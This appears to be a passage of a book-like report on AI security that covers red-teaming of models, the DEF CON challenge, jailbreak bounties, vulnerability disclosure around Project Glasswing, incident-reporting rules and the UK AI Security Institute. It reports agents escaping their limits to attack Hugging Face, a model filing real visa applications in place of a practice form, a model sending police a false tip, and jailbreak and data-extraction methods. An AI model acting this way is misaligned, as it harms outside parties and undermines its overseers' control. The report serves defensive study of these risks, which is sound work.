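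Catastrophic misuse fits this structure poorly. ATLAS has a technique for jailbreaks and an entry that groups financial, societal and other wider harms, but its maturity labels describe the evidence that a technique works, not the severity of the result. A jailbreak that produces an insulting poem could receive the same label as one that helps somebody make a biological weapon. ATT&CK now covers some misuse of AI by attackers, and its October 2026 release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE. The purpose of this coverage is still to help defenders recognise an intrusion.

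Misaligned models are even harder to classify, because both MITRE catalogues describe an adversary's behaviour. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an analyst could have used ATT&CK to describe each step they took, but would have needed other methods, such as examining the agents' training and reasoning, to work out why they attacked. OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers damage from a model's unexpected outputs whatever the cause, so it applies to a confused model as well as a manipulated one.

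Some of the mitigations, such as limited permissions and full logs, would help against a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one. There is little evidence yet of how many security staff go on to use them against misaligned agents. The catalogues prepare people best for the ordinary corporate jobs that the Australian founder described.

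## Red-teaming, from military exercises to model testing

Security teams can use a catalogue to learn which attacks to expect. To try those attacks, an organisation often authorises a red team, a group that acts as its adversary. AI companies now use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make their own models misbehave. The Malicious Use report recommended red-teaming to AI developers in 2018, but according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

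### Playing the enemy

By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for a group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). The term later widened to include devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as stand-ins for an enemy, as in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In 1998, for example, a committee chaired by Donald Rumsfeld examined the same data on ballistic missiles as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat.

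One of the longest-running red teams belonged to the US Navy. From the early 1970s, it looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines. Its members had access to the details of the submarine programme and were free to criticise it. They reported to a senior official outside the programme who could get the weaknesses fixed.

Few red teams had all these advantages, and the Board's chairman called the Pentagon's overall record "mixed at best". Members of the review had served on red teams and had rarely received a clear objective. Some teams lost their independence and told their sponsors what they wanted to hear. Others were so far from the decisions that nobody listened, or had too little contact with the people whose plans they were challenging. A team playing an enemy could also fail by assuming that the enemy thought like an American.

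### Authorised break-ins

Computer security professionals adopted the military practice of playing the enemy, but with narrower targets. In June 1997, the NSA acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver, a Pentagon exercise that included mock cyberattacks. Companies now hire red teams to break into their networks and sometimes their buildings. A team might have to take a particular hard drive from a server room, and its members often carry a letter of authorisation in case a guard stops them.

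Red-teaming overlaps with penetration testing, but defenders usually know that a penetration test is coming. A red team typically attacks unannounced, so the defenders, called the blue team, respond as they would to a real intruder. The exercise therefore tests whether the defenders notice the attack and how well they react, as well as whether an attacker can get in.

Many people who do this work came from outside government. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes how hackers, whom governments and the media had portrayed as criminals in the 1980s, gradually became professionals. In 1998, the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about computer security. Companies later hired many hackers to attack their systems.

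When red-teaming moved into computer security, it kept the independent adversary, the objective and the defender who responds, but it lost much of its role in challenging an organisation's assumptions. For example, a team told to steal a hard drive would not normally ask whether the company should have collected the data on it.

### When the target is a model

Red-teaming a language model usually means typing requests into it, reading the answers and adapting the next request. The table compares typical exercises, though practice varies in all three fields.

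| | Military | Computer security | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Defeat or question a particular plan | Reach a particular system or asset | Often any harmful output |
| Attacker | Modelled on a known enemy | Modelled on a likely intruder | An expert, a volunteer or another AI model |
| Defender | Opposing troops or planners | A blue team | Usually nobody until the test is over |

Model testing has mostly kept the practice of having someone try to make the system fail, though that person often works for the developer. It has often lost the other features. Feffer and colleagues found that developers more commonly looked for "harmful" behaviour in general than for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security. A tester who makes a chatbot insult someone may not have imitated anything a real attacker would want to do.

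Some security professionals resent the wider use of the term. One told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" when people apply it to fairness or transparency, and says "that's not really red-teaming". This is partly a dispute about professional territory, but the critics have a point, because many harms from AI involve no attacker, as when a model gives bad advice to someone who asked in good faith. Another practitioner told the researchers that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

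OpenAI acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it wrote in its GPT-4 documentation that "stress-testing" might be a better name for some of this work. The cyber ranges with AI defenders again include an opponent that responds, but the model being tested is the attacker, so the test measures its skill rather than its safeguards.

### The 2023 exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference could try to make eight language models misbehave. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Mislove, a White House official, called the event the first public assessment of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that supplied models.

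Each participant had 50 minutes and chose from 21 challenges on a *Jeopardy!*-style board, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Participants tried to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range or defame someone. In one of the few challenges that resembled a break-in, the participant played an employee who had to persuade an AI system administrator to give them administrator rights.

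The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days and held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 conversations that they thought had succeeded, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give the acceptance rate as 45%, which doesn't match these counts.)

People chose their own challenges and submitted only their apparent successes, so the 42% doesn't measure how often the models failed. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, compared with 191 for one about models overcorrecting for minority groups. The results also can't be used to rank the companies. The published data didn't identify each model's developer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra protections.

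OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) summarises the organisers' later analysis, which found that the most successful attempts were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. People might therefore cause a model to make errors without meaning to. In one exchange, a model described Qatar's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the analysis, thought companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions.

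The event put AI models in front of a large security audience, but its published statistics don't show how many participants were security professionals or what they did afterwards. At least 220 participants were students whom one of the organisers had flown in.

Later exercises had different tasks. In the next DEF CON contest, participants looked for flaws that the model's documentation did not cover, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. In late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and Asia-Pacific languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

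### How an exercise runs

Suppose a bank wants to test an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can move money between their accounts. A well-run exercise, based on the questions that Feffer and colleagues recommend asking, would go roughly like this:

1. The bank sets the scope. It decides whether to test the model alone or the whole assistant, and which harms matter most, such as revealing another customer's balance.
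2. It chooses testers who understand banking fraud as well as AI, and records which kinds of expertise the team lacks.
3. It decides how much access they get. They might see only what a customer sees, or they might also read the assistant's instructions and switch off its filters.
4. The testers try to cause the chosen harms, adapt to the assistant's answers and keep a record of each attempt.
5. Judges or a scoring program decide which attempts succeeded, using criteria that the bank set beforehand.
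6. The testers report what they found, what they did not test, and how much time and money they used. The bank then assigns someone to fix each problem and repeats the relevant tests.

Who the testers are affects what they are likely to find. The table summarises the three kinds of team in the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied.

| Testers | Typical conditions | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
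| Invited experts | Few limits on time; six to seven months of testing in two cases | Dangers outside their own fields |
| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes for each task | Dangers that take a long time to test |
| Other AI models | Large numbers of attempts, usually with full access to the target's weights | Harms that the scoring program does not recognise |

Some crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. More specific instructions would reduce this, but could also stop people from finding harms nobody expected.

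Scores can mislead too. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. If 200 of 10,000 attempts succeed, the rate is only 2%, but an attacker may need just one success. The rate also depends on who wrote the test questions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, based on interviews with 22 practitioners, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people create these questions.

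### Developers, outside firms and automated testing

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by January 2025, when it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team tries to imitate real attacks on complete systems and uses a common threat model to plan its work. This is closer to computer security than typing questions into a chatbot is. In the bank example, the model alone cannot move money, so testing only the model would miss the most costly failure.

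Bullwinkel and colleagues say in their eight lessons that automation can help testers cover more risks, but that people remain crucial. In a typical automated exercise, one AI model writes the requests, the model being tested answers them, and a program scores the answers. Developers can repeat the test cheaply whenever they change the model. Automation was already common in early research. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 42 combined large numbers of trial attempts with AI tools, and 20 relied on people alone.

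The Microsoft team also warns that red-teaming is not the same as safety benchmarking. A benchmark repeats a fixed set of tests so that results are comparable, whereas a red team is meant to find new failures. OpenAI's published refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model are useful for comparing the two, but they don't show how the safeguards would perform against people who study them and invent new attacks. Work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on published defences suggests that such people often do much better than the original tests imply.

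Outside firms also test some frontier models. Irregular's 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra measured how well the model could hack, not whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using that skill. Government institutes test both. A developer that says outsiders have "red-teamed" its model may mean either kind of test, so a reader needs to know which it was and whether the safeguards were on.

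Organisations still disagree about what red-teaming includes. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of the practice inside organisations, observes that its boundaries with auditing and content moderation have blurred. It recommends that organisations set goals, connect them to realistic threat models, and agree in advance how to report and fix problems. The Defense Science Board gave similar advice in 2003.

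### From executive order to EU law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the term into US policy and defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples were discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse, so the definition covered accidents as well as attacks. Developers of the most powerful models had to share their red-team results with the government, and NIST had to develop standards for the tests.

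This breadth meant people worried about quite different dangers could support the order, but it left developers unsure what to do. Feffer and colleagues note that the order did not settle who should do the testing or how to report and handle the results. In comments to NIST, even companies experienced in red-teaming asked for more concrete guidance.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. The EU's AI Act, which the Council adopted in May 2024, still requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to do and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, including to American companies that offer such models in Europe.

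### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies or governments treat it as an answer to every worry about AI. In the six exercises and 104 papers they reviewed, they found little agreement on whom to recruit, which attackers to imagine or what counts as success.

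Developers also published little. They released specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises, and didn't give the full cost of any. It was often hard to tell whether they had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders may recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

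Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could help attackers. The Navy's submarine team kept its findings secret too, but it answered to an official outside the programme who could order changes. The public has no similar assurance about most AI companies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) makes the related complaint that regulators rely on red-teaming although the public knows very little about how companies do it.

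Even a thorough and open exercise cannot show that a model is safe. A team that finds nothing may have asked the wrong questions or run out of time, and no team can test every possible conversation. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) accepts that good red-teaming helps find and fix vulnerabilities, but argues that it cannot replace enforceable rules or give the public a say in how companies use AI.

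Another of Feffer and colleagues' criticisms is less persuasive. They found that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms that people may disagree about, such as hate speech or instructions for building a bomb. They thought this focus took attention away from clearer harms, such as leaks of private data, and encouraged developers to make models too cautious. Overcaution is a real problem (one model refused to say where to buy a can of Coke), but as Qi and colleagues argued about jailbreaks, a broken safeguard matters even when the answer it was meant to block is harmless.

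The best reply to the charge of theatre is that, in all six exercises in the same study, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Developers can use such findings without claiming to have found everything. For example, after researchers showed that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data, OpenAI changed the product to make this less likely, although Feffer and colleagues describe such a response as rare. The Microsoft team doesn't claim that its work proves safety, and says AI safety and security will never be "solved".

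Companies accept that penetration testing can't prove a network is secure, but it gives them a list of things to repair. Red-teaming an AI model has the same limit, and the flaws it finds are harder to repair, because training the model to refuse the requests that testers tried may leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones. A developer therefore has to look for new variations after each fix.

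None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model. Anthropic's delay of Mythos in April 2026 suggests that tests can now affect a release, at least when the model writes working exploits for other people's software rather than offensive text.

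## Vulnerability disclosure and incident reporting

Once a red team finds a flaw, it has to decide whom to tell and when. Software companies and security researchers argued about this for decades, and most now follow conventions called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. AI developers have borrowed these conventions for their own models, with mixed results. AI models have also begun to find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can repair them, which strains the conventions in software security, where they originated.

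### The bargain behind coordinated disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed image crashes a program that hospitals use to share scans. She would normally proceed like this:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers and explains how to reproduce the crash.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is.
3. They request an identifier, usually a CVE number in the public register of vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
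4. They write a fix, test it and release it.
5. The researcher publishes the details, often a few weeks later so that hospitals have time to install the fix. If the maintainers miss an agreed deadline, traditionally 90 days after her report, she publishes anyway.

The researcher could have published the flaw at once and taken the credit, or sold it to criminals. By waiting, she gives the maintainers time to protect their users. In return, they are supposed to take her report seriously and not sue her. The deadline matters because a company could otherwise leave an embarrassing flaw unfixed for years. It also causes disputes, such as the 2015 clash between Google and Microsoft over Google's rigid 90-day policy, according to Tech Brew.

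In a bug bounty program, a company lists the systems that people may test and pays for valid reports of flaws, with larger rewards for more serious ones. This works as long as a false report takes some effort to write, because the company has to read every report.

### GPT-2 and weaknesses without a patch

OpenAI tried something similar with a whole model in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, and called the limited release an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

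OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse with outside researchers and to build a detector. The detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking its results. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This lack of evidence doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile, because the model may never have been very dangerous, and misuse of generated text is hard to spot.

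Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the comparison with software in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), asking whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway and whether defenders can find and spread a remedy. Software defenders are well placed to do this, because a maintainer can correct the code once and send the correction to millions of computers.

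Many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are in people and institutions, which cannot be patched like software. If a model can imitate a relative's voice, banks would have to change how they check callers, and families would have to learn to be suspicious. Biological weaknesses can take even longer to fix, because a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against assuming that publication usually favours defenders, as it often does in software.

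This is a good argument against copying the 90-day rule for every AI discovery, but it is weaker for a faulty filter on a company's own service, because the company can replace the filter in an afternoon.

### Protection for outside testers

Disclosure depends on outsiders being able to look for flaws without being penalized. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms of service discouraged such testing. The terms often prohibited the requests a tester needs to make, and a company could close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

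Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed disclosure rules, and not to suspend accounts for such research. More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and that companies could let suspended users appeal.

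Existing protection for hackers covers only some testing of AI systems. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. A person who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice may not count as a security researcher, and the policy does not prevent a company from closing her account.

A larger group, again led by Longpre, made a more detailed proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They chose "flaw" because it is broader than "vulnerability" and includes harmful behaviour that no attacker caused. They wanted a standard report form, company programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared centre to pass each report to every organisation it affects.

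### One flaw, many models

The shared centre matters because developers train their models in similar ways, and thousands of products run on a few of those models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of odd-looking text that defeated their safeguards. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the team could not see, often on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. The team warned the companies before publishing.

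A researcher with fewer contacts might not know whom to warn. Telling every company that uses a model increases the chance of a leak, but telling only the largest leaves the others exposed. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a system, modelled on software vulnerability disclosure, for telling one another about serious risks and remedies. Such a system would help developers warn one another, but it would do little for an outside researcher whose report they ignore.

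It is also hard to tell when a flaw in a model has been fixed. A software maintainer can rerun the input that crashed a program and see whether it still crashes, but a model may refuse a request and then answer a reworded version, or answer the original on the tenth attempt. In 2023, researchers extracted some of ChatGPT's training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI could block that request, but doing so did not remove the memorised text from the model.

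Developers could define "fixed" by how often new attacks succeed after the change, as long as someone other than the fix's designers writes the attacks. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested. If a developer has released a model's weights, it can't correct copies that others have already downloaded.

One of the first bounties, which OpenAI opened in April 2023, paid up to $20,000 but excluded jailbreaks because the company did not regard them as separate bugs that it could fix directly. Developers later began to pay for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful questions. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, separate from its channel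 for ordinary security flaws.

These bounties cover severe misuse much better than the wider range of flaws Longpre and colleagues had in mind. The companies also keep more control over publication than is usual in software. Anthropic says in its bounty terms that it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation first. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, however, it sets a disclosure deadline.

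### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic extended the idea of warning defenders first from individual vulnerabilities to a whole model. It gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could repair important software, and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

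This case fits the software comparison better than GPT-2 did, because the defenders could turn what the model found into patches. But Anthropic could control access only to its own model, and a competitor could build an equally capable one at any time. Governments can also interfere, as the US government did in June when, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), it used its export-control powers to withdraw the later Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released it to vetted defenders. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams in three tiers, with the fewest restrictions for those who test systems such as power grids.

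Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Anthropic has published more about its own search of open-source software. The table compares the May figures, from its update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) and its dashboard, with the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

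| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer by November, because people had to check them first. Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% of those real. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 possible flaws directly to projects without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

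The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic may miss some repairs, since maintainers don't always announce them. The company said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies can repair their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

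### The argument over the numbers

Bruce Schneier, whose phrase "security mindset" Yudkowsky had borrowed, criticized the project in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called it a "fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. The 90-day disclosure window was still open for many of the reports when he wrote, so secrecy was normal then, but it became harder to defend as the deadlines passed.

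VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) took up the criticism in November. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 as patched. Anthropic keeps most details out of the ledger until a flaw's disclosure window closes, which may explain the gap. VulnCheck also compared the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is unfair to the maintainers because they did not know about most of them.

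VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is also doubtful. The ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The increase is evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic, which had to lower some of its totals.

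VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have arrived in time. The figure does not measure how dangerous the unpublished flaws are.

### The effect on maintainers

In 2025 the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer software, received many reports of vulnerabilities that AI had invented, including some in functions that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, the project's leader, asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN they soon stopped admitting it. Those he banned could return under new names. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

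By April, curl had stopped receiving such junk and was getting a growing number of good reports, nearly all written with AI's help, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). This was harder on the maintainers in one respect, because they could dismiss an invented flaw quickly but had to investigate a plausible one. Stenberg said in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that each issue took hours to days of work, though the fix itself was usually quick. The project stopped accepting security reports in July to let its maintainers rest, and resumed on 3 August, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*.

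In November, curl received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities at once from Anthropic's free scanning service, for which it had volunteered. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real bug, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Anthropic's 94% measures something closer to the first figure. The curl team had recently raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, which lowers the second.

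Other projects have similar trouble. OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 of which led to a published CVE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source bounty program on 1 October 2026 after a rise in invalid ones, and will reconsider early in 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

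Checking reports before sending them seems to help. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, each of the 99 checked reports came with a suggested fix, and maintainers had repaired 55 of the flaws by 15 November. That is a much higher share than Anthropic's 12%, though the pilot was small and the companies had to pay specialists to do work that volunteers would otherwise have done. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching, according to The Next Web (2026). The credits pay for AI use, but much of the shortage is of people who understand the code.

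### Shorter deadlines

The traditional 90-day disclosure deadline is based on the assumption that a second person is unlikely to find the same flaw in that time. Anthropic no longer believes this, because different models increasingly find the same bugs. It announced new deadlines in November, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) compares them with the old ones.

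| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

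A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports.

The reasoning is sound if attackers are close behind. Keeping a flaw secret for long then protects nobody, and users would be better off knowing to disconnect the affected systems. But a deadline speeds up repairs only when the maintainers could have worked faster. Anthropic has already left some serious reports unpublished past the 90-day limit and given those maintainers 30 more days. A volunteer who could not repair a flaw in three months may not manage it in one more, and publication would then help attackers who lack a good AI model of their own.

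The curl project has partly abandoned secrecy and now publishes more of the vulnerability reports it receives early, so that anyone can help assess and fix the flaws. This seems reasonable for minor flaws that many people's tools can find, but secrecy still has advantages for serious ones. When someone reported a serious flaw in autumn 2026, the team fixed it privately and moved its next release forward by a few weeks.

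### Legal duties to report incidents

A vulnerability report describes harm that could happen, whereas an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Several laws now require AI developers to report the most serious incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

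| Jurisdiction | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm, such as to health or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
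| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

California's definition sets a high threshold. It covers cases where losing control of a model causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It would exclude many stranger but less harmful events.

One such event came to light in October 2026. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in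 July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 24-hour reporting limit does little good if it starts only when the developer discovers the problem, which can take two months.

### Compulsory reporting in Washington

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement set no penalties. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two days later, its chair, Jay Clayton, still described compulsory reporting as under consideration,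 MeriTalk (2026) reported. Headlines that called reporting mandatory were therefore premature. The task force's 120 days run until mid-February 2027, and its reported charter covers whether to create a legal duty to report, according to Hindustan Times.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance the day after the meeting. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information. The July attack on Hugging Face was both, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits and targeted another company's systems. Under the guidance, the agents' actions would not have been the primary cause of a control incident if an outsider had directed them through prompt injection.

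This brings the accident framing into a reporting system that security agencies help run. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. An agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment harms nobody, but ten similar attempts at different companies might reveal a shared weakness.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about such events. A useful report includes what failed, who knew and when, and Hoefer points out that a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want the same information. GovAI has recommended ways to encourage early and candid reports. Promising not to use reports against the companies that file them would probably bring in more reports, but might also protect companies that had been careless. An outside researcher who finds a software flaw can publish it if the company does nothing, but there may be no outsider who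 knows about an incident inside a developer's own tests. The voluntary guidance calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, which would let investigators check a company's account later.

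## The UK institute, from AI Safety to AI Security

A government needs staff who understand AI models if it is to check a developer's account of an incident. The British government had very few in June 2023, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, began leading a new AI taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the second name change would not alter the institute's work, but critics thought the work would become narrower.

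### The Frontier AI Taskforce

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named the first seven members of its advisory board. Three held national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The Taskforce explained that several risks from frontier models involved national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, were appointed for their knowledge of AI. The other two were a doctor and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the Bletchley Park summit.

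The Taskforce's research staff had worked at companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft, or at non-profit and university groups that studied AI safety. For cybersecurity, the Taskforce partnered with Trail of Bits, which later came second in DARPA's contest. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, led the work for the Taskforce. The founders of another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. Security officials had a say before the institute existed, but AI researchers did most of the research.

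### The first research areas

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, such as help with cybercrime or weapons.
- **Societal impacts**, including psychological effects, biased answers and systemic discrimination.
- **System safety and security**, mainly how well safeguards resist attack.
- **Loss of control**, including models that deceive people or copy themselves.

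DSIT also argued that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. A university can check a chatbot for bias but can't normally consult classified material on weapons. This practical constraint would have pushed a state institute towards security however people talked about AI risk.

The institute did test for bias at first, and presented some of the results at Bletchley Park. In one experiment (AI Safety Institute, 2024), researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. If a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian. The researchers also found that newer image generators still produced stereotypes.

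But the institute was already giving bias less attention a year before the renaming. In the same February 2024 document, it said its future work on societal impacts would study how AI affects the people who use it and which tasks they use it for, concentrating on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. The headline tests in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May under the old name, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. In November, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported tests of 16 models and still listed impacts on society among their subjects, but did not mention bias.

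### What Peter Kyle announced

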